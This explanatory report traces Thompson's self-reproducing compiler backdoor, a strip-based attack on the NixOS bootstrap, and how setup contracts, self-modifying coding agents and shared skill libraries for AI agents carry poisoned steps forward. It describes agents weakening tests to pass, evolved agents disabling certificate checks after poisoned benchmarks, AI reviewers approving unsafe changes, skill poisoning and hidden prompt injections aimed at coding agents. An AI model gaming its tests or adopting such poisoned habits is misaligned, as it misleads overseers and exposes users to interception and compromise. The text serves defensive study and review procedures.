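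Cox was surprised that the whole attack took only 99 lines of code and a 20-line script. He also made a similar change to the current Go compiler. The change persisted after he restored the clean source and rebuilt the compiler, so the method doesn't depend on anything peculiar to the 1970s.

Thompson had tried his compiler on colleagues in another group, known as PWB. Cox dates the code to between June 1974 and June 1975, and reconstructed what followed from several people's recollections, which differ on minor points. Thompson got the group to copy the poisoned compiler, and in time their login program acquired the backdoor too. But a bug in Thompson's code made the compiler slightly larger each time it compiled itself. The group noticed the growth, eventually broke the chain of copying and got a clean compiler. Thompson says they never found the cause. All the accounts agree that the compiler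 spread no further.

So the colleagues stopped the attack without understanding it, and they had a clue only because Thompson had made a mistake. One trial is little evidence of how long a more careful version would last. But it shows that people can notice an effect of the attack, such as a file that grows for no apparent reason, even when the source code contains no trace of it.

### The Air Force report behind the lecture

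Thompson credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document" about the security of Multics, an operating system that let many people share one computer, and asked readers to help him identify it. The document was *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis* (Karger and Schell, 1974). Karger and Schell were Air Force officers who had set out to find ways of breaking into Multics.

Their report uses the term "trap door" for a backdoor. An attacker who changes a binary directly leaves no trace in the source, but the change disappears when someone recompiles the program. Karger and Schell saw that an attacker could avoid this by altering the compiler. Most of the innermost part of Multics was written in PL/I, and so was the PL/I compiler. An altered compiler could therefore add a trap door to the operating system and copy its own alteration into later builds of the compiler.

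They didn't build this version, but they considered it practical. They put its cost at perhaps five times the figures given elsewhere in the report, which were about 18 hours of work and $80 of computer time for a simpler trap door that they did plant. They wrote that even costs several hundred times higher would be "nominal to a foreign agent".

The report also describes a variant closely related to environment contracts, in which an attacker alters the code that starts the system so that it inserts other trap doors during startup. Karger and Schell judged that such a change could resist both detection and recompilation, because system initialisation is usually "a very complex and poorly understood procedure". Setting up a modern software project is similarly complex and poorly understood, which is why agents save the steps once they have found them.

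In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) describe how they planted another trap door, a harmless one, in the Multics development system at MIT to see whether Honeywell, which sold Multics, would catch it. Honeywell shipped it to a machine at the Pentagon. Nobody found it until about a year after the report came out, when an odd error during a security audit at General Motors led to its discovery. The episode shows that a supplier's ordinary quality checks can miss a deliberate change, but it is not evidence about Thompson's attack, because this trap door did not copy itself.

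Van Vleck, who wrote the part of Multics that stored passwords, recalls in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security* that the Air Force insisted on having all the source code so that it could, in theory, inspect every line and recompile the whole system. He thinks the source gave some extra assurance but no guarantee. Unless the Air Force wrote its own PL/I compiler from scratch, a compromised compiler could have put the trap door back.

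The US government's criteria for secure computer systems, known as the Orange Book, required developers of systems in its highest class, A1, to build new versions from source with a compiler kept under strict control. Karger and Schell trace that rule to their warning about compilers. They sent Thompson a copy of their report, and he corrected the citation when his lecture was reprinted.

### From compilers to any tool that handles programs

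Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Hardly anyone could follow this literally, because they would have to write their own compiler and operating system and design the processor. His more precise claim is that no amount of checking the source will protect people who use untrusted code. His example supports that claim, but it doesn't show that every kind of check must fail. Cox, for instance, recommends diverse double-compiling, which rebuilds a compiler with an independent one and compares the results.

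Thompson also said that he could have used "any program-handling program" instead of a compiler. He mentioned assemblers (which translate low-level code), loaders (which prepare programs to run), and the microcode inside a processor. He thought the backdoor would be harder to detect at lower levels.

In July 2026, Sharma (2026), a doctoral researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, and other researchers tested this with a common tool called strip. Strip takes a finished program and removes information that helps developers find bugs but isn't needed to run the program. It never reads or writes source code.

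The researchers chose NixOS, a version of Linux that builds its software from written recipes. Because it needs tools to build its tools, NixOS starts from a bootstrap seed, a small set of ready-made programs. It uses these to build new versions of the same tools in several rounds. The last round produces the standard environment, which builds everything else.

The researchers altered one program in the seed, its copy of strip. When the system built a new strip from clean source, the old copy processed it, as it does every finished program, and passed the alteration on. This happened again in later rounds, and the strip in the final standard environment contained the alteration. The system's records no longer listed the seed as a dependency of that environment, so anyone who inspected them would have found no link to the altered program.

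The team then built the complete graphical installer for NixOS, which contains 1,199 package outputs. The altered strip added a harmless visible message to each program it processed, so the researchers could check whether a program was affected by running it. Of the 3,791 programs they could run from the command line, 3,790 displayed the message. The exception was Firefox, whose build recipe skips strip. The affected programs were written in several languages, including C, Rust and Go. A poisoned C compiler could not have reached them all directly, but strip could because it works on finished programs, whatever language they were written in.

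Every package in the installer built successfully. The researchers also ran the NixOS functional tests, which start a virtual machine, use its graphical programs and install the operating system from scratch, and none failed. Such tests check whether software does what it should, so they can easily miss added behavior that doesn't interfere with that.

The figure of 3,790 out of 3,791 measures only how far the alteration spread once it was in the seed. The researchers gave themselves access to the seed, so they didn't test how hard it would be to put the alteration there. They tested one version of NixOS on one type of processor, and they warn that their method may not carry over directly to other Linux distributions, which have different bootstrap procedures and may not use strip by default.

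### Which tools can pass a change to their successors

The researchers list three conditions that a tool must meet to carry this kind of attack:

1. The system trusts a ready-made copy of the tool before it has built one from source.
2. An older copy of the tool alters a newly built copy of the same tool.
3. The altered copy goes on to do the same in later builds.

They use the term "successor edge" for the step where the old copy handles its replacement. Without that step, an altered tool, like the compiler in the table that affects only login, can damage other programs but can't pass the change to its successor.

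The team examined close to forty tools that the NixOS build process calls directly. Besides strip, a tool called patchelf meets all three conditions. It adjusts finished programs so they can find the shared code they need, and an old copy of patchelf adjusts each new one. The copying tools cp and install are plausible carriers, but whether they qualify depends on each package's installation commands. Many other tools meet only the first condition. The seed contains make, tar and sed, for example, but they normally run build commands, unpack archives and edit text, and don't usually rewrite a finished copy of themselves.

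The researchers also compare their altered strip with Thompson's compiler by dividing each attack into four roles.

| Role | Thompson's compiler | Altered strip |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation: the normal job that gives the tool access to other programs | Translates source code | Removes unneeded information from finished programs |
| Recognition: how the attack determines where to act | Looks for a pattern in the source | Checks the name of the program it is in |
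| Implantation: how the change enters another program | Goes in with the code that the compiler generates | Goes straight into the finished program |
| Successor edge: the step at which an old copy handles its replacement | Compiles the next compiler | Strips the next strip |

Both attacks are hard to spot because the tools' normal job is to transform files. People expect a compiler to produce a new binary and `strip` to modify an existing one, so a changed file is no reason for suspicion.

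The two attacks' ways of recognizing targets differ more than the table suggests. Thompson's compiler altered only login and the compiler itself. The altered strip changed nearly every program it handled, but the added material spread further only from copies of strip. The researchers chose this wide reach and the visible message to make the effect easy to measure.

### Whether this is more than a virus

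Some programmers who discussed the experiment online called it an ordinary file virus, meaning malware that attaches itself to other programs, of a kind familiar on DOS and Windows decades ago. One called this example crippled because only strip can infect other files. Others pointed out that Thompson had already made the general point in his remark about program-handling programs.

The claim of novelty is largely right. Thompson's remark covers strip, and the security researcher David Maynor argued in 2004 that other trusted build tools could be the weak link, but neither built an example with such a tool. The 2026 experiment shows that the attack works through the full build of a real operating system and shows how many programs it reaches.

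The comparison with a virus is less convincing. An ordinary file virus spreads when someone runs an infected program, and rebuilding that program from clean source on a clean machine removes it. In the NixOS experiment, the alteration spreads through rebuilding. The critics reply that any malware on a build machine can infect what the machine produces, and that it could keep running between builds. That is true, but the altered strip doesn't need any process to stay running. It is part of the finished system, so it can also affect software that someone later builds with that system on another machine.

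Another programmer in the discussion objected that NixOS had already reduced the seed for ordinary PCs to 181 bytes, far too small to hold a ready-made copy of strip. By then, the attack as demonstrated would have applied only to other kinds of processor.

Criminals also seem to have little need for anything so elaborate. Cox notes that "there are far easier ways to mount a supply chain attack", and package worms such as Shai-Hulud support his point. Shai-Hulud needed only stolen logins to spread, and its malicious code was in source that people could read. Compilers have been attacked at least once, in 2009, when a virus called Win32.Induc infected installations of the Delphi compiler, which then infected the programs they compiled.

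After a worm like Shai-Hulud, maintainers can restore a package by rebuilding it from its original source with clean tools. But if a build tool is poisoned in Thompson's way, they first have to replace it with a copy built without any use of the poisoned one.

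## Whether a setup contract can pass a change on to later contracts

A bad setup contract would be as hard to remove as Thompson's backdoor only if it could affect the contract that replaces it. The old contract has no effect if a writing agent produces the new one from scratch using the repository, but if agents edit the existing contract, anything in it can carry over to the new version.

No published experiment appears to have tested either process with setup contracts. The best evidence comes from agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools, and from libraries of shared skills that agents use and add to.

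### Frozen contracts

Once a contract passes the clean replay, BootstrapAgent freezes it, and later agents use it unchanged. The table applies the three conditions from the NixOS experiment to a frozen contract and to one that agents revise.

| Condition | Frozen contract | Contract that agents revise |
|---|---|---|
| Agents trust a ready-made copy | Yes | Yes |
| The old copy affects the making of the new one | No, if the new one comes from the repository alone | Yes, because the agent that writes the new version has read the old one |
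| The altered copy does the same to later versions | No | Possibly, depending on what each agent keeps |

A poisoned frozen contract can still reach many agents. All 200 agents in the earlier example could run the same harmful command, but none of them would write another contract because of it. Once somebody withdraws the file, it affects no new agents.

Before the freeze, however, each repair edits the previous draft. Fu and colleagues allow up to 20 rounds of repair, and three more if the clean replay fails. The repair rules protect commands that have already worked, so a harmful command that works in the second round will probably still be there at the end. The system's sanity check compares each repaired draft with the original plan, the evidence map and the strongest test that can run locally. In the experiments, it caught 11 cases in 212 projects where a repair had weakened the contract's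 tests. It would probably miss a harmful installation step, which doesn't weaken any test.

Writing a new contract from the repository alone is also harder than it sounds. The old .bootstrap folder is part of the repository unless someone removes it. When Fu and colleagues compared agents with and without a contract, they hid the folder from the agents without one. Setup commands may also change the project's own files, which BootstrapAgent permits and logs as a warning. If someone commits those changes, the next agent to write a contract will read them as evidence about the project.

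Even a deleted contract remains in the project's version history. Roesner and Kohno (2026) ran into a similar problem by accident in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 programming exercises whose tests and model answers were supposed to be hidden, but Claude sometimes recovered both from the history. They fixed this by removing the history from the agent's container. A team that wants a fresh contract should do the same, and also remove the old folder and undo any changes the old contract made to the project.

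### Contracts that agents revise

Many teams will probably prefer to revise an existing contract rather than write a new one. A contract has to change as its project changes, and if only one command has stopped working, having an agent fix that command is quicker than starting over.

The next version then depends on four things:

C<sub>n+1</sub> = W(R, C<sub>n</sub>, A, x)

Here C<sub>n</sub> is the nth finished version of the contract, W is the process of writing the next one, and R is the repository. A is everything the agent brings to the job, including its model, its own instructions and its saved memory, and x is chance. When an agent writes a contract from scratch, the formula no longer includes C<sub>n</sub>.

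A bad step can survive simply because nobody removes it. An agent that has to fix a broken database installation has no reason to change a working command three lines above. If each revision has a 90% chance of keeping the bad step, the chance that it survives ten revisions is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%. If each revision has a 99% chance of keeping it, that figure rises to about 90%. These percentages are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the real ones.

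This is ordinary inheritance, and it is weaker than Thompson's attack. His backdoor came back after he had removed every trace of it from the source code. If a person deletes a bad command from a contract, the next revision starts from clean text, and the command returns only if something else restores it, such as the agent's memory or instructions, a changed file in the repository, or a copy of the contract in another project. So a team checking whether a deleted step could come back has to look at what else its agents save and read.

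### How a contract differs from a compiler

The writing agent is the closest counterpart to Thompson's compiler because it turns a repository into a contract, much as a compiler turns source code into a binary. A compiler's binary can be the next compiler, but a contract is never the next agent, so it can affect the next contract only if an agent reads it before writing that one or saves something from it for later use.

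A contract is also readable. Thompson's backdoor was only in the binary, but a reviewer of a contract reads the same commands that the machine runs, and version control shows which lines changed. This helps less when a command downloads another program, because the contract doesn't show what that program does.

Thompson's poisoned binary could reproduce itself exactly, but an agent writing a new version of a contract may drop a bad step by luck or add one that was in no earlier version. This can happen because a language model chooses each word partly at random. Fu and colleagues ran theirs at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves much of this randomness in place.

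A contract's repair notes are harder to clean up than a compiler because an agent reads for meaning. Rewriting the right part of the compiler's source could stop Thompson's attack, but an agent can follow bad advice even after somebody has reworded it or moved it to another file.

Finally, a team can cheaply throw a contract away and start again, whereas a new compiler usually needs an existing one to build it.

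### An experiment with agents that rewrite themselves

A self-modifying agent edits its own instructions, tools or code and then runs the edited version, so unlike a frozen contract, it can pass changes on to later versions. In September 2026, Roesner and Kohno tested whether an outsider could use this to make later versions of a coding agent write insecure programs.

In their threat model, the agent and its language model are sound at the start, and the attacker can't change either. The attacker controls only the benchmark, a set of test tasks that the agent uses to judge itself. The agent attempts the tasks, gets a score, studies the record of its attempts and changes itself to try to score higher. The attack succeeds if later versions write insecure code for ordinary tasks unrelated to the benchmark.

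The researchers tried this on three published systems. One of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine, edits its own code, for instance to give itself new tools. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces proof with testing and keeps an archive of earlier agents from which new ones can branch. The agent can't edit the process that selects which agents to build on, but that process relies on benchmark scores, which a poisoned benchmark controls.

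In these experiments, SICA (Self-Improving Coding Agent) mainly changed the instructions it gives itself. Three language models review each change before it takes effect. Hyperagents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, has one agent that does the tasks and another that can rewrite the instructions of both. There are many other such designs. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

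The main experiment concerned website certificates, which let a program confirm that it has reached the real site. A program that skips this check still works, but someone who intercepts the connection can read or change the data. Roesner and Kohno made two benchmarks, one clean and one poisoned, each with five tasks in which the agent had to write code that fetches data from a web address. The only difference was that the poisoned benchmark's servers lacked valid certificates, so an agent could pass its tests only by turning the check off.

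The Darwin Gödel Machine then went through 12 generations of changes, SICA four and Hyperagents five. Afterwards, each evolved agent attempted ten neutral tasks three times each. The servers in these tasks had valid certificates, so the agents had no reason to skip the certificate check. The table gives the number of unsafe solutions out of 30 for each run, and a dash marks an unreported control.

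| System | Model | After poisoned tests | After clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified by the researchers | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified by the researchers | gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified by the researchers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 | – |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 (one run) | – |
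| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |

The attack succeeded in seven of the 11 poisoned runs. Every solution in those seven runs was unsafe, compared with none of the 240 solutions in the eight control runs. The difference is far too large to be chance, but one or two runs per combination are too few to estimate reliably how often the attack would work.

The agents generalized too broadly from the tests. In some runs, the saved instruction was to turn off the check only when a certificate required it, but the agent turned it off everywhere.

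Roesner and Kohno also tested whether the habit appeared only in tasks that resembled the benchmark. They wrote five larger tasks in which fetching data was a minor detail, including one to install a software package. The contaminated agents produced unsafe code in 13 to 15 of 15 attempts when the task mentioned HTTPS, the secure web protocol, and in 10 to 15 when only the web address indicated HTTPS. Agents that had not evolved produced no unsafe code.

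### Where the attack failed

The attack did not work on the Darwin Gödel Machine as published. Its standard prompt tells the agent to look for general improvements and avoid fixes for particular tasks, and in early trials the agent never proposed the kind of tool the attack needed. The researchers therefore rewrote part of the prompt to encourage such tools, a change that an attacker in their threat model could not make. The successes with this system show what could happen under a different design. Only the results for SICA and Hyperagents come from systems whose prompts the researchers did not change.

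The model mattered too. In the modified Darwin Gödel Machine, gpt-oss-120b built an unsafe tool in one of two runs but never used it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 built tools that kept the check on by default. But Sonnet 4.5 wrote unsafe code every time in SICA and Hyperagents, so a model's good behaviour in one system isn't reliable evidence of how it will behave in another.

Most of the other security faults did not spread well. The researchers began with five, including the certificate fault, and dropped three after preliminary trials. The other remaining fault, a hidden backdoor in programs that look up records, failed in every full run but one, where it appeared in 12 of 30 solutions. Two faults tried later had mixed results. Agents skipped a check on digital signatures in 15 to 43 of 48 solutions, depending on the system. They also loaded configuration files in a less safe way in 9 to 30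 of 30 solutions, although in two of the three systems they chose a less dangerous option than the researchers intended.

Every task in the poisoned benchmarks pushed towards the same fault. Roesner and Kohno do not know whether the attack would work if a few poisoned tasks were mixed into a large, ordinary benchmark. They also know of no one who has used these three systems to write production software.

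### Removing the fault afterwards

The researchers next took one contaminated agent from each system and let it keep evolving on other benchmarks. Each agent then again attempted each of the ten neutral tasks three times, and the table shows how many of its 30 solutions were unsafe.

| Benchmark used for further evolution | Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned tests | 29 | 30 | 29 |
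| Clean certificate tests | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security tests, with one certificate task added | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tests designed to penalise this fault | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Clean tests made almost no difference because a program that skips the certificate check can still fetch a page from a server with a valid certificate. The fault therefore never lowered an agent's score, and the agent had no reason to remove it.

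It is more worrying that the general security tests failed, because one of them did cover certificates. That task gave the web address only when the program ran, so its description contained no sign of HTTPS. The agent passed about half the time by not using its unsafe habit, but kept using it wherever a task mentioned HTTPS.

Only tests written for this particular fault had a large effect, and they fully cured only one of the three systems, Hyperagents, which deleted the bad instruction. SICA made the instruction conditional, so the agent wrote safe code on the neutral tasks but still carried the instruction. The Darwin Gödel Machine added a second, safe tool but kept the unsafe one and still used it some of the time. A defender who doesn't know what the fault is can't write such tests, so it is safer to return to a version from before the contamination.

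### The reviewers who approved the change

SICA's three reviewers did not stop the unsafe instruction. In the runs with Qwen, all three supported turning the check off in every case. Their objections were about complexity and testing.

In the run with Sonnet, the agent that proposes changes noticed the problem. It called the behaviour a "security anti-pattern" and suggested turning the check off only when necessary. In response, the reviewers asked for simpler guidance, and the unsafe instruction stayed in the final agent.

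Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer and told it to veto anything that raised a security problem. It approved the first change, saying the setting was only a test, and half of the neutral tasks then had unsafe solutions. In the next generation it objected, and all the solutions were safe. This was a single trial, but it suggests a security reviewer can help but can also be swayed by the need to pass the tests. The researchers suggest giving such a reviewer a veto that high scores can't override.

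A reviewer of setup contracts would face the same pressure, because an unsafe command is often what finally makes the build work. It would be sensible to review security separately from whether the contract passes.

### What applies to setup contracts

The lesson about clean tests applies most directly, because a contract that turns off certificate checks would pass a clean replay, just as agents that turned them off passed the clean benchmark. Agents could revise that contract ten times, replay it successfully after each revision, and still leave the fault in place.

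A contract also contains repair notes, not only commands, and a later agent may apply a note outside the conditions it was written for. For example, a note about one server with an expired certificate may be correct when the writing agent saves it, but a later agent could apply it to every download.

The experiment also suggests that replacing a faulty contract may not help if the agent that wrote it has picked up an unsafe habit. That agent can put the same fault into every contract it writes, even from a clean repository. This is much closer to Thompson's attack than a bad line that survives several revisions, because the fault is in the tool rather than its input. The team would have to get the replacement from an agent that does not share the first one's saved instructions, tools or memory.

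Roesner and Kohno's success rates do not carry over to setup contracts. Their agents changed their own instructions and tools, which they then used for every task, whereas a contract normally affects work on one project. The poisoned benchmark also rewarded the fault in each generation, but a bad step in a contract may bring no benefit and survive only because nobody looks at it. An agent might remove such a step while tidying up, or leave it for years.

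### Shared skills that agents copy and rewrite

Skill libraries, which can hold code or written advice, are more like contracts that agents revise. In some systems, agents read existing skills and write new ones into the same library for other agents to use.

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EVOMAL*, put eight malicious skills into a library with 232 harmless ones. They gave agents based on six models 153 programming tasks and asked them to write a reusable tool for each. The agents could read the stored skills but not run them. Depending on the model, the agents copied the malicious code into a new skill on 20.3% to 41.8% of the tasks. The researchers had designed the planted skills to encourage copying, but one model still copied the code 11.1% of the time without that design.

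They then removed the eight original skills and continued for five rounds, replacing half the library in each round with skills the agents had written. In the last round, agents using Qwen3 still wrote malicious skills on 68% of tasks. The rate for Gemma 4 rose by about five percentage points to 29.4%, and the rate for Devstral held steady. The spread stopped immediately with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax and faded slowly with GPT-OSS.

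DeepSeek had copied the malicious code most often in the first experiment, so a tendency to copy can't explain the difference. Its new skills were so specific to one task that later agents had no reason to look them up. Qwen3 wrote general-purpose skills that kept turning up in unrelated work. Wu and colleagues express this with a formula from the study of epidemics:

ρ = c × q × φ

Here c is the chance that an agent copies the bad code after reading it, q is the average number of times per round that agents retrieve a given bad skill, and φ is the share of new skills that stay in the library. If ρ is above 1, each bad skill leads to more than one new bad skill on average, and their number can grow. If ρ is below 1, the bad skills eventually die out. With DeepSeek, the formula wrongly predicted that they would keep spreading, apparently because similar copies competed to be retrieved.

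By the same reasoning, a single project's contract is probably less dangerous than a shared library. Each version of the contract has only one successor, so a bad step can't multiply within the project, and if each new version has a steady chance of dropping the step, it will eventually be lost. This protection disappears if agents use contracts from other projects as templates. One bad contract could then have many successors, and correcting the original would not correct the copies.

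Agents may also revise a shared skill based on what happened when others used it. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, studied two systems that do this from records of earlier work. The researchers controlled three of the 30 records in each trial and could not edit the skill. The behaviour they planted appeared in the revised skill in 546 of 600 trials with SkillClaw, which pools records from many users, and in 369 of 600 with Trace2Skill.

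One of the four planted behaviours changed the source from which packages are installed, and such a change could easily appear in a setup contract. SkillClaw adopted it in 124 of 150 trials, ranging from 7 of 25 with GPT-5.4 to 25 of 25 with three other models. The researchers had switched off SkillClaw's optional quality checks. They used harmless stand-ins and examined only the text of the revised skill, so the trials did not measure how often a later agent would act on the change.

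Chen and colleagues stopped after one revision. They warn of a possible loop in which agents follow a bad skill and their records then make the behaviour look well tested. The same could happen with a contract. If 200 agents run a bad step without trouble, an agent that revises the contract will see 200 successful uses, even though they all result from one decision. Nobody has yet measured this effect over several revisions.

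Removing the original records may not stop an attack either. *SkillJack* (Tencent Zhuque Lab, 2026) found that 80.0% of attacks that worked through a learned skill continued after the poisoned records were removed. The skills were also harder to detect than the records. In one system, a safety detector flagged 98.5% of the poisoned records but only 11.4% of the skills that agents derived from them.

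*SkillPoison* (2026) notes that openly malicious behaviour is difficult to turn into a lasting skill because it tends not to build up through an agent's experience. But the paper also presents an attack that avoids this difficulty, so relying on the difficulty as a defence would be unwise.

Wu and colleagues propose a stronger barrier, keeping new skills in quarantine until a curator approves and signs them. Agents can't retrieve quarantined skills, so a bad one can't lead to more. The first malicious skill can still do harm if it gets past the curator. A similar rule for contracts would freeze each version until someone approves the next, so contracts could still be revised, but one version couldn't automatically lead to another.

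### Is this "trusting trust" again?

The security researchers Raghavan and Schneier (2025) compared AI agents with Thompson's compiler in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, before these experiments appeared. They argue that agents observe, orient, decide and act (the OODA loop) using information that an attacker may control, and that saved information carries the damage from one cycle to the next. They call this Thompson's attack "all over again" and write, "Poisoned states generate poisoned outputs, which poison future states."

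Their example is a long conversation that contains a prompt injection. If the agent summarises the conversation, the summary may contain the injection too. If the user clears everything, the injection is removed, but the useful context is lost as well. Later studies support much of this. The malicious skills in Wu and colleagues' library outlasted the originals in three of six cases, and Roesner and Kohno's agents kept their unsafe habit through several generations of clean tests.

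But the comparison overlooks that recompiling the compiler from clean source did not remove Thompson's attack, which is why it was so hard to escape. Raghavan and Schneier accept that clearing an agent's saved information removes the poison, but they object to what the agent loses. For a setup contract that loss is small, since another agent can usually work out the steps again in less than half an hour. Roesner and Kohno, who took their title from Thompson's lecture, also say that their attack is less reliable than his because it depends on the model and the agent's design, which the attacker doesn't control.

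Raghavan and Schneier also claim that AI systems can't verify their own integrity, because the check relies on the same corrupted mechanism as the thing it checks. SICA's three reviewers fit that description well. The added security reviewer fits it only in part. It used the same model and faced the same pressure, but it rejected the unsafe change on its second attempt. A contract also doesn't need an AI system to check it, because a person can read it.

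## Reading the contract and replaying it before use

A person who has to decide whether agents may use a contract can check it in five steps:

1. Read every command and every note.
2. Trace each command to the file in the repository that supports it.
3. Follow everything the commands download or call.
4. Replay the contract in a fresh container.
5. Compare the contract's checks with the project's own tests.

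Reading the contract comes before replaying it because the replay runs every command, including any harmful one. For the same reason, the container should hold no passwords or other secrets. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on setup contracts, but researchers have tested most of its parts, usually on agent skills, which also combine scripts with written advice.

### Reading the commands and tracing them

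The contract's list of safety warnings is a good place to start. BootstrapAgent's prompts allow remote installers, scripts that a command downloads from a website and runs immediately, and the system logs them in this list. Many honest projects install their tools this way, so a warning is only a reason to look more closely. A command that isn't on the list hasn't passed any safety test.

The reviewer should read the notes as carefully as the scripts, and should read their raw text, not the formatted page. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments (passages marked as invisible to readers), but an agent that loads the file receives them. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items, and four more in README files.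 They tried the 43 attacks on five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, but no model carried out any after the researchers removed the HTML comments. Removing such comments from a contract's notes is therefore a simple precaution worth taking, even though the attack is rare.

To trace a command, the reviewer opens the file named in the evidence map and checks that it recommends that command. Some legitimate commands have no such source because the writing agent found them by trial and error. For these, the reviewer can ask which error the command fixed, or delete it and replay the contract. If everything still passes, the contract probably doesn't need the command. This test won't expose a harmful action inside a command that the project needs. Tracing can also miss an attack, because the README that recommends a command may be poisoned.

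### Following what the commands download

A command can look harmless because the harmful part is in a file that it runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects where an agent runs the same routine command to clear out old build files. The build file in one project deletes only those files, while the build file in the other also deletes the source code and the change history.

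*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports, 31 of which involved approval prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. In one report, approving a prompt to run a project's setup script meant approving whatever code the script contained. The reviewer of a contract therefore has to read each script that a command calls, and any scripts those call in turn.

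Packages are harder to review because there are so many. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that installing an average npm package means implicitly trusting 79 others. npm automatically runs any installation scripts in a package with the full rights of the developer installing it. Only 2.2% of packages have such scripts, which would be about two of the 79, so a reviewer with limited time can begin with those.

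Reading all 79 packages would take much longer, almost three hours at the speed of Guo's team. That team needed about 287 hours of expert time to review 7,787 suspected malicious packages, or roughly two minutes each, with two scanners flagging the suspicious lines. Few teams will spend that long reading every contract's packages, so they will usually have to run some code that nobody on the team has read.

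### What the clean replay has to pass

BootstrapAgent accepts a contract only if it meets this condition:

Valid(R, C) = 1 if Y<sub>I</sub> = Y<sub>D</sub> = Y<sub>M</sub> = pass, and 0 otherwise

Here R is the repository, C is the contract, and Y<sub>I</sub>, Y<sub>D</sub> and Y<sub>M</sub> are the results of setup, diagnostics and minimal verification in a fresh container. The system also rejects contracts that depend on something outside the container, hide a failed command, or use a meaningless test, such as printing the Python version.

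The container has to be fresh because earlier attempts leave things behind. A contract may work after 12 rounds of repair only because round four installed a library that the final version no longer mentions. The next agent, starting from an empty container, would then fail.

The sanity check is there because an agent that keeps failing a test can "fix" the contract by replacing the test with an easier one. After each repair, the system compares the new draft with the original plan, the evidence map and the strongest test that can run locally. If the repair has weakened the tests, the agent has to write another.

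Fu and colleagues measured both safeguards. The table shows how often the sanity check caught a weakened test and how the success rate changed when the researchers accepted contracts without a clean replay.

| Collection | Weakened tests caught | Success with clean replay | Success without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repo2Run | 5 of 122 | 95.9% | 95.1% | 0.8 points |
| ExecutionAgent | 4 of 50 | 84.0% | 82.0% | 2.0 points |
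| Installamatic | 2 of 40 | 95.0% | 90.0% | 5.0 points |

The differences in the last column are one, one and two projects, or four out of 212. These were presumably contracts that worked only in a container that had already been used. Differences this small could also be chance, since the model's output varies from run to run. The clean replay is still worth keeping because it requires one more run of the setup, and a contract that fails it is useless to the next agent.

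The sanity check caught about one contract in 20, although nobody was attacking the system and the agents were only trying to pass. The number of weakened tests it missed is unknown.

### Comparing the checks with the project's own tests

The sanity check looks for tests that became weaker during repair. A contract whose tests were weak from the start may still pass, so a person should compare the contract's checks with what the project's maintainers run.

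The reviewer should be able to see which tests the contract leaves out, and why, by comparing its checks with the project's CI configuration, the natural standard. Some omissions are reasonable, since BootstrapAgent's minimal verification is supposed to be the least demanding check that can be trusted. But if the project has 400 tests that run on any laptop and the contract only checks that the main package loads, passing that check is weak evidence that the environment works.

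Fu and colleagues describe several bad repairs that agents tend to make on large or poorly documented projects. An agent may skip a dependency, guess a version number, or weaken the verification to suppress the latest error. A reviewer can look for each of these in the contract's history. A skipped dependency is the easiest to miss, because the agent may also have removed the tests that needed it.

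### Why a passing contract can still do harm

Suppose someone adds a command to the setup that copies a file of passwords to an outside server. The command finishes without an error and changes nothing in the project. Setup passes, the diagnostics find the right versions, and the tests succeed as before. If a stands for the extra command, then

Valid(R, C + a) = Valid(R, C)

for any a that finishes normally and leaves alone everything that the later stages examine. Neither the sanity check nor ten more replays would reveal the command.

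The validity rule was designed to check whether the project works after setup. Fu and colleagues did not test the system against an attacker. All 212 repositories came from existing public collections, and the paper's appendices give the prompts, time limits and repair budgets but describe no trial with a planted file or command. The 92.9% success rate therefore shows how often the setup works, not how often it is safe. In BootstrapAgent's design, only the review that Fu and colleagues ask maintainers to do could stop a harmful command that doesn't break the setup.

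### Recording what the setup does

A replay can provide evidence about harm if somebody records what the setup does. The record should include the files it reads and changes, the programs it starts and the outside servers it contacts.

Two experiments suggest that this helps a lot. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) had the same AI system judge 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills with different kinds of evidence. The evidence included recordings of an agent trying out each skill in an isolated container for up to five minutes. The agent skipped dangerous actions but noted that the skill called for them.

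| Evidence given to the AI system | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's text | 54 of 80 | 21 of 60 |
| Text and a scanner's findings | 28 of 80 | 3 of 60 |
| Text and the recording | 63 of 80 | 5 of 60 |
| Text, scanner's findings and recording | 68 of 80 | 5 of 60 |

With the recording, the system caught more malicious skills and raised far fewer false alarms. Given only the scanner's findings, it flagged skills so cautiously that it missed almost two-thirds of the malicious ones.

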